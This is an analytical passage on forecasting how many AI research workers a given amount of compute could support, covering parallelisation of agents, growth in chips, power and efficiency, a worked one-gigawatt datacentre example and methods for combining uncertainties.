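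Brown gave most of the credit to the model. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wouldn't attribute even 10% of it to using many agents, and that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't checked, because running thousands of agents is so expensive. At $53 an hour, the low estimate of what OpenAI's agents cost at list prices, the run would have used about $47 million of tokens. Brown doesn't expect parallel agents to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he didn't rule out a threefold increase.

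Agents that choose their own research questions have done less well. Times Higher Education reported on an early study in which 936 agents worked for 12 weeks in laboratories run by people. The agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses within broad themes set by people. They produced 936 studies, on subjects such as how to improve language models after their initial training.

In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' work scored higher for rigour, clarity and detail about how to reproduce it, but lower for novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. At those rates, the agents' 936 studies contain about as many papers with something new as 210 human papers would. The agents covered a similar range of topics to people, but without human direction they tended to study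 small, openly available models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

Some of the novelty ratings came from language models that read only the text, so they are weaker evidence than experts' judgements would be. The study also provides little evidence about the parallelisation exponent. Each agent typically took one project from start to finish, and the agents exchanged only about 9,500 messages in total, or ten each. They were closer to 936 separate researchers with a shared chat room than to a large team, so the number of papers would rise in proportion to the number of agents, though the number of new ideas might not.

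Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested quality by giving research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. The papers' authors may have favoured their own approach, and two cases are very few. Still, in most other tests, agents try to improve a fixed score that a program can check, whereas these agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

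If 1,000 copies of such an agent all made the same mistake, the extra copies would only add to the reviewing. Reviewing ideas before they are tested can also be misleading. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers found a language model's ideas more novel than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher.

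### How to measure the exponent

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This method understates how useful the extra workers are, because later improvements are harder to find than early ones and larger groups reach more of them.

Experimenters could avoid this by fixing the target instead. They would start groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies from the same code and record how long each group took to reach the same training speed, so that every group had to make the same improvement. If 100 copies were ten times as fast as one, the exponent would be 0.5, and if they were 25 times as fast, it would be 0.7. A few repeats would be enough to measure that difference reliably, but doubling the group would again be too small a change.

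Each agent would need its own chips for experiments, or larger groups would spend more time queuing. At $420 of tokens per agent per workday, an eight-hour run with 1,000 agents would cost $420,000 at list prices, plus the chips. A leading developer could easily afford this.

NanoGPT may no longer be the best choice, because people have already improved the code a great deal and models may have learned the published solutions during training. A new problem of the same kind would avoid both difficulties. The experimenters could repeat the test with a mixture of models, and with and without shared records, to find out how much of the waste comes from similar ideas and how much from poor coordination. The result would probably be too optimistic for open-ended research, where agents can't check their progress so easily.

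Trammell's paper also suggests a cheaper study, which would check how many past improvements to NanoGPT depend on earlier ones. Different researchers could have found the independent improvements at the same time, but a larger workforce couldn't have found the dependent ones much sooner.

### Tasks that no AI worker can do

If output follows a power law in the number of workers, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that some number of first-year computer-science students would then be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

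His model instead divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. Higher efficiency is like having more AI workers on the same chips.

If a laboratory has L human researchers and AI can do a share *a* of the tasks, its research effort can't exceed

L ÷ (1 − *a*)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

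however many AI workers it has. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, rather than between labour and experiments. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. The table applies his full formula to show a laboratory's research effort as a multiple of what its people could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1,000 AI workers per person | 10,000 AI workers per person | Unlimited AI workers |
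|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 210 | 315 | 370 |
| 99% | 960 | 7,800 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, 1,000 AI workers per person already bring the laboratory close to its limit. When it can do 90% of them, having ten times as many AI workers increases research effort by only about half. If σ is 0, the limits in the last column fall to 2, 10 and 100.

These figures don't allow for duplicated work. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, the 210-fold effort in the table would make progress about 14 times as fast, and ten times as many AI workers would raise that to 18 times.

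Tadepalli also asked whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. In his model, this requires capability and efficiency to both improve fast enough, because the slower one eventually determines the pace. For each, he calculated a return, similar to r, that must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs over the published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, although he warns that this isn't the probability of such an acceleration. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

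In this model, tasks that only people can do are less of an obstacle than sceptics might expect, because AI is quickly learning to do them. That conclusion depends on how Tadepalli measures capability. Nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. He assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it.

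A task's length is a reasonable guide to its difficulty in software engineering, where long tasks have more steps that can go wrong, but a worse guide in research judgement. By Tadepalli's measure, deciding which of several experiments is worth running would be one of the easiest tasks in a researcher's job, because an experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to do it.

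## Projecting the number to later years

To turn a count for today into a forecast, forecasters multiply it by the expected growth of each term in the calculation:

workers later = workers today × hardware × research share × efficiency ÷ tokens per working day

Each term on the right, except the number of workers today, is a growth factor for the whole period, so a value of 3 means the quantity triples. Hardware is the stock of H100-equivalents, and research share is the fraction of that stock that runs AI workers. Efficiency is the number of tokens one H100-equivalent can produce, and the last term is the number of tokens a model needs to do a day of human work. Errors compound from year to year, so a forecaster who sets the yearly growth factor 50% too high overestimates the workforce by a factor of 3.4 after three years and 7.6 after five.

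### Growth in hardware

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity over several years, and it did so in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million |

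The fleet grew about 17-fold in two years, or fourfold a year. Power roughly tripled each year, and more efficient chips account for the rest. (Epoch AI's older figure of 1.1 million dates from October 2025, when the fleet was still growing quickly.)

The growth rate is less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million for the fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI also rounded its power figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so a figure of 0.2 could be off by up to a quarter. Epoch AI's other estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives almost the same total for 2025 (1.64 million) but a higher one for 2024 (506,000). The fleet therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power figures, but 3.2-fold according to the spending figures. Over three years, those rates would multiply the fleet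 by 93 and 34 respectively.

Other measures of hardware have grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading single machines doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, with 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip 1.6 times as fast. The right rate depends on what is being forecast. For a datacentre that is already full, the hardware growth factor is 1 until the owner replaces the chips.

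### Growth in the research share

The share of hardware that runs AI workers can grow very quickly, but the 100-fold rise in six months that OpenAI reported for its coding agents can't continue for long. If a company used 6% of its chips to run AI researchers, as Dean projected, that share could grow at most 17-fold, and growing that much would leave no chips for experiments, training or customers.

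Forecasters can also count this growth twice. The estimates of 7 million and 20 million workers by Denain, Chan and their colleagues already assume that all of OpenAI's inference compute runs AI workers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, so the share of compute running AI workers could at most double from the level in those estimates. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, so inference's share had already grown by 2025.

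### Efficiency at a fixed capability

Researchers usually measure efficiency by how fast the price of a given benchmark score falls. Epoch AI found declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions falling 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not last. Rates differ widely even within mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of problems and 3.2-fold on another.

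Multiplying such a figure by growth in H100-equivalents counts better chips twice, because they both lower the price of tokens and raise the number of H100-equivalents. Removing the 40% a year that comes from hardware reduces Epoch AI's newer estimate from 13-fold a year to about 9-fold.

A more serious problem is that laboratories don't keep running the same model. Suppose a company's chips can run a million copies of its best model. A year later, the same chips could run 9 million copies of an equally good model. By then, though, the company has a better model and wants its researchers to use it. If the new model needs as much computing power per copy as the old one did, the company can still run only a million copies, and the year's progress has improved the copies without adding to their number.

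Market prices fit this account. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, because flagship models that reason before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

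A forecaster can count AI workers as capable as today's, or AI workers that run the newest model, but shouldn't combine the growth rate of the first count with the abilities of the second. The first count becomes useful once some model can do a researcher's whole job, though even then the company might prefer fewer, better workers.

### Growth in tokens per task

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two possible reasons why newer models tend to use more tokens per task. Models now take on tasks that would take a person longer, and they may also use more compute for each hour of human work they replace. Only the second reduces the number of AI researchers a datacentre could sustain. If one model does an hour's work with 1 million tokens and its successor does eight hours' work with 8 million, tokens per task have risen eightfold,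 but tokens per hour of human work haven't changed.

In another post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concludes that longer tasks explain the increase. It estimates that leading models do tasks at the limit of their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. That percentage has not risen as models have improved. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, 3% comes to $36 for a day's work.

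Toby Ord expects costs to be a more lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference compute, which would push developers towards longer outputs. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

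Direct measurements don't yet settle the question. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplies each model's price per token by the number of tokens it writes on a fixed set of tests, then adjusts for quality. The resulting index rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025. If the reported figures are changes in the natural logarithm, as they appear to be, that is a rise of about 36%, with an interval from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold rise. A version that compares prices over 13 months shows a fall of about 38%, and its interval also includes zero. The token counts are the main weakness. They date from August 2026, though the paper applies them to all earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value during the period.

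If Redwood Research is right that each worker running the newest model costs a constant amount, the number of these workers grows in line with the money spent on running them. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, so its spending is growing 2.4-fold to threefold a year. The table compares this growth with growth at a fixed capability, starting from 7 million workers and holding the research share constant.

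| Workers counted | Growth per year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| As good as today's | 4 (hardware) × 9 (efficiency) = 36-fold | 9 billion |
| Running the newest model | 3-fold (spending) | 63 million |

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 140 after two years, even though they start from the same count and describe the same company.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's projection

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a projection of the first kind for the whole world. It measures AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. On the trends of early 2025, it estimates that this effort grows 25-fold a year, which is a 10-fold gain from efficiency multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from inference compute.

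They give two reasons for the 10-fold figure. The first is that OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, while less than three years later a better model cost about 4 cents. The second is that effective training compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, was growing more than 10-fold a year, and developers can use extra training to make a smaller model as good as a larger one.

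The second reason is weaker than the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite experiments on a board game in which training and running compute traded off roughly one for one. But they add in the same footnote that for language models, halving the compute needed to run a model takes about four times as much effective training compute. At that rate, a 10-fold increase in effective training compute would cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only 3.2, and research effort would grow 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

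Their two scenarios cover the decade after AI research effort matches that of humanity.

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Inference compute | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The assumptions about inference compute explain little of the gap, since they differ by a factor of only 1.25 a year. Training compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of two. In the conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and automated research doesn't start a cycle in which better software speeds up the next improvement. In the aggressive scenario, AI matches human researchers early and the cycle starts. MacAskill and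 Moorhouse think the cycle is about as likely to happen as not.

Both scenarios assume that the research share stays constant and that each worker always needs the same amount of computing at a given efficiency. They also count every gain in training as more workers of the same quality. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this makes their figures too low, because a company could run fewer but smarter workers where that helps more.

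The hardware growth in the aggressive scenario is hard to believe. Inference compute would grow 10,000-fold in ten years. If computing per watt keeps improving by 40% a year, it will rise 29-fold over that period, so power would have to grow about 350-fold. The world's AI hardware needed more than 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Multiplying that by 350 gives about 3,500 gigawatts, or 2.6 times the total generating capacity that Dean projected for the United States in 2027. The conservative scenario would need about 350 gigawatts, a quarter of that US capacity.

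MacAskill and Moorhouse based the 10,000-fold figure on how far the largest training run could grow. But a training run can grow by using a larger share of the world's chips, without any increase in the world's total.

Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the aggressive scenario. They calculate that a century of technological progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort, or a doubling each year, after allowing for some duplicated work. Even the conservative scenario exceeds that by a wide margin, although the calculation treats research mainly as thinking, and experiments as something that slows it down.

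### Checking the chip forecast in AI 2027

In April 2025, Dean projected that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) offers a way to check this projection.

| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 6.7 million sold |
| World, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million operating |
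| OpenAI, average for 2025 | 1 million | about 1.1 million |
| OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |

(The 6.7 million follows from Epoch AI's finding that the stock tripled in 2025, and the 1.1 million is halfway between its figures for the start and end of the year. Another of Dean's tables puts the spending at $12.5 billion.)

Dean built his total from chip production, so the fairest comparison is with the number of chips sold, and by that measure his forecast was only 10% too low. This was partly because two errors offset each other. He started from too many chips, but he expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, when it tripled. The test was also easy, because by his own estimate the world already had 10 million H100-equivalents when he published.

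The errors will probably stop cancelling out. Dean expected 40 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects growth in 2026 to be similar to 2025's, which would bring the number sold to about 60 million. Even if hardware arrives faster than he forecast, that is weak evidence about his figures for AI researchers, which depend on how a company divides its chips and how small its models become.

### Chips sold, installed and announced

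Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once the manufacturer has delivered them, whether or not they are running, and doesn't subtract those that owners have retired. The manufacturer often delivers to a company that assembles servers, which then go to a datacentre, where technicians install and test them. Epoch AI assumes that these steps take between one and a half and six months. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in 2025 and later cut it to weeks. Overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025.

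Such delays matter because the stock of chips grows fast. When it triples every year, the latest quarter's sales make up 24% of all chips ever sold, and the latest two quarters' sales make up 42%. With a delay of two quarters, fewer than 12 million of 20 million H100-equivalents sold are in operation.

Announced capacity is an even worse guide to the number of working chips. Companies announce the capacity a site or fleet should reach in several years, usually in gigawatts and often without saying which equipment the figure includes. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment, which would mean OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the figure covered whole sites, the total would be just over 1 million. Dividing a site's power by a chip's rated power overstates the number of chips even more, because a datacentre draws about twice as much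 power as its chips alone.

Adding up several companies' announcements can also count the same chips twice. Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which would appear in both Anthropic's total and the owner's. And some chips that run a developer's models can't be moved to research. Microsoft's servers for OpenAI's models may have added as much as 25% to OpenAI's fleet, but OpenAI doesn't control them.

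### Limits from power, memory chips and money

If OpenAI's power capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 51 a year later. Dean expected all the AI datacentres in the United States to need about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2027. OpenAI's plans already fall short of the trend. Epoch AI reports that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12 gigawatts would mean capacity grew 2.5-fold a year.

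OpenAI and Anthropic have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers produce chips.

Dean thought production would depend on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, and on advanced packaging, which joins the two. He expected capacity for each to double every year, but lowered his estimate of growth in chip production to 1.65-fold because newer designs are harder to make. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing power produced would grow about 2.2-fold. Newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025, so these limits were looser than he thought, at least for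 that year. After 2027, he expected a shortage of the silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut chips to limit growth in production to about 1.25-fold a year, or 1.7-fold in computing power. A forecaster who extends OpenAI's fourfold growth to 2030 has to explain where the chips would come from.

Money has not yet been the tightest limit on growth in compute. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. But the industry's investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, increasing their compute fourfold each year would require investment to more than double annually. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027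 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's American GDP. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Shortages also reduce how much computing power a budget can rent. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for capacity that Epoch AI estimates at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or $4.50 an hour for each. OpenAI seems to have paid about $1.70 an hour in 2025. A budget of $50 billion would rent 3.4 million H100-equivalents for a year at OpenAI's price, but only 1.3 million at Google's.

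If investment stopped growing, computing power would still increase for years, because companies would keep adding chips faster than they retired them and new chips would be better than old ones. The number of AI workers as good as today's would rise too. But if a worker that runs the newest model always costs the same, a company with a flat budget could improve its AI workforce without enlarging it.

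## One gigawatt worked through by each method

Published headcounts differ partly because they describe different companies in different years, and so assume different amounts of hardware. To remove that difference, this section applies every method to the same datacentre, which has one gigawatt of power for computing equipment and 900,000 H100-equivalents.

### The site and its cost

The figure of 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt is close to the ratio in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which was about 917,000 according to Epoch AI's estimates. Of the five largest sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026, some were above that figure and some were below it.

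| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.18 million |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.79 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.24 million |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1.14 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1.21 million |

New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, is the real datacentre most like the example. It uses Amazon's own Trainium chips and has less computing power per watt than the other four sites. OpenAI's average computing power per watt for 2025 is also lower than at those four, presumably because its fleet included older chips.

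The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a site contains. When it doesn't, it infers the type from what the owner has been buying and calculates the number of chips from the site's power, so the ratio mostly reflects the assumed chip. The power figures are estimates too. For Abilene, Epoch AI found six values between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, including cooling, and settled on 147. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November, 300 megawatts less than in the table.

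Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment for large cloud companies and 1.4 times for others. If the gigawatt had to power the whole site, the 900,000 H100-equivalents would therefore fall to about 750,000 for a large cloud company and 640,000 for others.

At Epoch AI's prices, the example site costs $38 billion up front and $8.5 billion a year, with the annual figure including a share of the purchase price. Those prices are for Nvidia's GB200 systems, but Epoch AI applies the same price per watt to all chips. With 900,000 H100-equivalents at the site, each costs about $42,000 up front and $9,400 a year.

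Newer equipment may cost more per gigawatt. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which builds servers, estimates $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's next generation. Up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each would account for $32 billion of that. Foxconn expects electricity to cost $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation to be about six times as much, for a total of roughly $9 billion a year. The newer chips are also faster, so the price per H100-equivalent might not rise.

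### The results

The results in the first column of the next table are for a site used entirely for research. For the methods that count workers or agents, this means that every chip runs those workers or agents, and none are left for experiments.

The last column assumes a more realistic division, in which the owner splits computing power evenly between customers and research, about as OpenAI did in 2025. It also assumes that a tenth of the research half, or 45,000 H100-equivalents, runs AI workers. This is 5% of the site, close to the 4% to 6% in Dean's forecast for AI 2027. If the owner divides the remaining research hardware nine to one between experiments and final training runs, as Josh You estimated for OpenAI in 2024, experiments get about 365,000 H100-equivalents.

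| What the method counts | Working for the whole site | Whole site | Realistic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-equivalents | 900,000 ÷ 4.1 H100-equivalents each | 220,000 | 11,000 |
| Copies at human thinking speed, using a model trained on the site | 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (1.3 × 10^13 FLOP per token × 8.3 tokens a second) | 1.7 million | 85,000 |
| Copies at 52 times human speed | Dean's projection for late 2027, on about the same computing power | 600,000 | 30,000 |
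| AI workers, by tokens | 900,000 ÷ 0.07 H100-equivalents each | 13 million | 650,000 |
| Teams of ten AI workers | 900,000 ÷ (0.7 + 64 for experiments) | 14,000 | 5,700 |
| Agents that never stop, by hardware use | 900,000 × 8 hours ÷ 25 H100-hours per agent-workday | 290,000 | 14,000 |
| Agents that never stop, at list prices | $8.5 billion ÷ $460,000 a year each | 18,000 | 900 |

(The last row's realistic share is 5% of the site's yearly cost.)

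A brain-equivalent is an amount of arithmetic, so the site supports 220,000 of them whatever software it runs. Carlsmith's main range of estimates for the brain gives between 2,200 and 22 million.

The second row applies Finnveden's rule for copies on a training cluster. If the whole site trained a model for 90 days at 35% utilisation, with 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have about 6.4 trillion active parameters. Running that model at 10% utilisation, the site could then produce 14 million tokens a second. The 1.7 million copies therefore measure text output, with each copy producing text at human speed.

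Dean's copies are faster, but the table counts each as one regardless of speed. He expected a leading company to devote 6% of its 15 million H100-equivalents, or 900,000, to AI researchers in late 2027. His figure relies on a hypothetical chip, so the example site could not run as many copies of the same model at that speed.

Epoch AI's token estimate of 13 million AI workers means that AI would complete 13 million days of human work each day, on tasks it can already do. The estimate includes no hardware for experiments.

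Each of the 14,000 teams has such hardware, and the number of teams depends almost entirely on how much each one has. If every team needed a GPT-4-sized training run each month, the whole site could sustain only about 56 teams. That figure is scaled up from Lee's calculation for Fairwater Atlanta in late 2025, when that site had about 370,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count.

The agents in the last two rows are programs that run around the clock, whether or not they achieve anything. Each uses three agent-workdays a day, or 1,095 a year. At $420 per agent-workday, the figure derived from OpenAI's reports, that costs about $460,000 a year, so a company with $12 billion a year to spend on agents could run about 26,000 of them.

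### What causes the gaps

There are 60 times as many AI workers (13 million) as brain-equivalents, or 20 times as many after allowing for working hours. The factor of 20 arises because a brain-equivalent does about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours, whereas Epoch AI's central figures imply that a model like GPT-5 does a day's work with about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

A larger model could remove much of that advantage. At Epoch AI's implied rate of 2.7 million tokens per working day, the 6.4-trillion-parameter model in the second row would do the work of 450,000 people instead of 13 million. At the same rate, Dean's 600,000 copies equal about 8 million AI workers, so his result is much closer to the token estimate than it first appears.

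The 290,000 agents do 870,000 agent-workdays a day. That is still only about a fifteenth of the 13 million days of work in the token estimate, because each agent-workday at OpenAI seems to take about 15 times as much hardware.

Using list prices lowers the estimate from 290,000 agents to 18,000, though the agents are the same. List prices seem to be about ten times what OpenAI pays to rent the hardware, and that rent is about 1.6 times what the example site costs its owner. The 18,000 figure is the right one for a customer buying tokens.

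Reserving 64 accelerators per team for experiments limits the datacentre to 14,000 teams with 140,000 AI workers in total, about a hundredth of the token estimate. In the realistic division, the hardware set aside for running workers could support 115 workers in each of the 5,700 teams, while the example has only ten per team. How useful the other 105 would be depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

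The 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running at any one time in August 2026 provide a rough check. At 25 H100-hours per agent-workday, they would occupy 94,000 H100-equivalents, a believable 8% of the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The true share could be much lower, because Anthropic probably had more chips by August and its agents may use less compute than OpenAI's.

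The realistic column also includes safety research, which a forecaster interested only in how fast AI improves might exclude. Mint reports that in one week of July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development computing for safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%.

### Combining the uncertainties

Because forecasters multiply their inputs together, they should combine the errors on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. Suppose a calculation has four inputs, and the forecaster is confident of them to within factors of 3, 10, 2 and 3. If every input were off by its full margin in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 3 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 180.

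Independent errors rarely line up like that. Some will make the answer too high while others make it too low, so the usual method squares the logarithms, adds them and takes the square root:

log K = √((log k₁)² + (log k₂)² + (log k₃)² + (log k₄)²)

Here k₁ to k₄ are the four error factors and K is the error factor for the answer. The base-10 logarithms of the four factors are 0.48, 1, 0.30 and 0.48. Their squares add up to 1.55, and the square root of that is 1.24, so K is 10^1.24, or about 17. The forecaster should be confident that the true value is within a factor of about 17 of the answer.

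Squaring the errors makes the largest one dominate. Removing the factor-of-two error would narrow the result only from 17 times to 16, while removing the tenfold error would narrow it to between five and six times.

The ranges must all have the same confidence level before they are combined. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent factor at 90% confidence is about 1.5, which can be combined with other 90% ranges.

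The overall uncertainty changes if the two threefold errors are correlated. If they always go in the same direction, they act like one ninefold error, and the uncertainty rises from a factor of 17 to a factor of 26. It falls to a factor of 11 if they always go in opposite directions, because they then cancel out.

Errors in some inputs to an estimate of AI workers probably compound each other, while errors in others partly cancel. An agent that works on longer problems tends to use more tokens and also runs the hardware less efficiently, because its cache grows. Both effects reduce the number of workers, so a forecaster who underestimates the length of the problems will make two errors in the same direction. A larger model takes more computing per token but may need fewer tokens to finish a job, so treating those two inputs as independent would exaggerate the uncertainty.

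Chan and colleagues' token total comes from Epoch AI's 2025 method, so any mistake in that method affects both estimates, and their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Similarly, every row in the table above that starts from 900,000 H100-equivalents shares any error in that figure. Changing it to 1.2 million would raise all those headcounts by about a third without changing the ratios between them.

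A wide range also raises the average above the median. If the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve, and the 90% range extends a factor of 17 either side of the median, the average is about 4.5 times the median because the upper end includes some enormous values. A median of 13 million workers then goes with an average of around 60 million. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could publish these different numbers if one reported the median and the other the average.

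Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's workforce runs from one-seventeenth of its median to about 43 times its median. Scaled to the example site, the interval is 750,000 to about 560 million AI workers.

### Which inputs matter most

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how many expert-level AI workers a fixed yearly budget could support if all the hardware ran workers. The table below takes the low and high values of each input from earlier sections and combines them by the method above, assuming that all the ranges are equally reliable and the errors are independent. The last column shows each input's share of the sum of the squared logarithms.

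| Input | Range | High ÷ low | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per token | 100 billion to 20 trillion FLOP | 200 | 62% |
| Tokens per working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 | 27% |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 6 | 7% |
| Attempts that succeed | 25% to 79% | 3.2 | 3% |
| Yearly cost, for equipment lasting seven or three years | $7 billion to $13 billion | 1.9 | 0.8% |
| H100-equivalents per gigawatt | 0.79 million to 1.24 million | 1.6 | 0.4% |
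| Purchase price per gigawatt | $38 billion to $47 billion | 1.2 | 0.1% |

The combined uncertainty is a factor of about 29 in either direction. Knowing exactly how long the equipment lasts would reduce this only to 28.8, while knowing how much computing an expert-level model needs per token would reduce it to about 8.

Hardware price and lifetime are therefore among the smallest sources of uncertainty. Price matters more for a company that rents. The prices OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025 and Google agreed to pay in 2026 differ by a factor of 2.6, but even that difference would account for only about 2% of the total uncertainty.

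If the question is restricted to tasks that today's models can do, the computing per token spans a factor of six instead of 200, using Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5. The combined uncertainty falls to a factor of about 10 in either direction, and the number of tokens per working day becomes the biggest unknown.

The number of teams a site could sustain depends more on the experiment hardware each team uses than on any input in the table. Estimates and forecasts for a team of ten workers range from about four H100-equivalents, under Dean's split for late 2027, to 2,100 at OpenAI in 2024, by You's estimate. The example site could sustain about 190,000 teams at the low figure and 430 at the high one. The computing per token hardly matters for teams with much more experiment hardware.

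The ranking omits the share of hardware that runs AI workers because the owner chooses it. But a forecaster who doesn't know the owner's plans should include it, since going from the whole site to the realistic 5% reduces the number of workers by a factor of 20, more than the full range for utilisation does.

### A checklist for reading an estimate

- **Which hardware?** Check whether a figure in gigawatts covers the computing equipment or the whole site, and whether the site is running yet. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin tops Epoch AI's ranking of planned sites at 2.26 gigawatts, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to be complete until 2028.
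- **As of when?** Abilene's computing power doubled between May and November 2026.
- **Whose price?** The same agents can look more than ten times as expensive at list prices as they do at the owner's cost.
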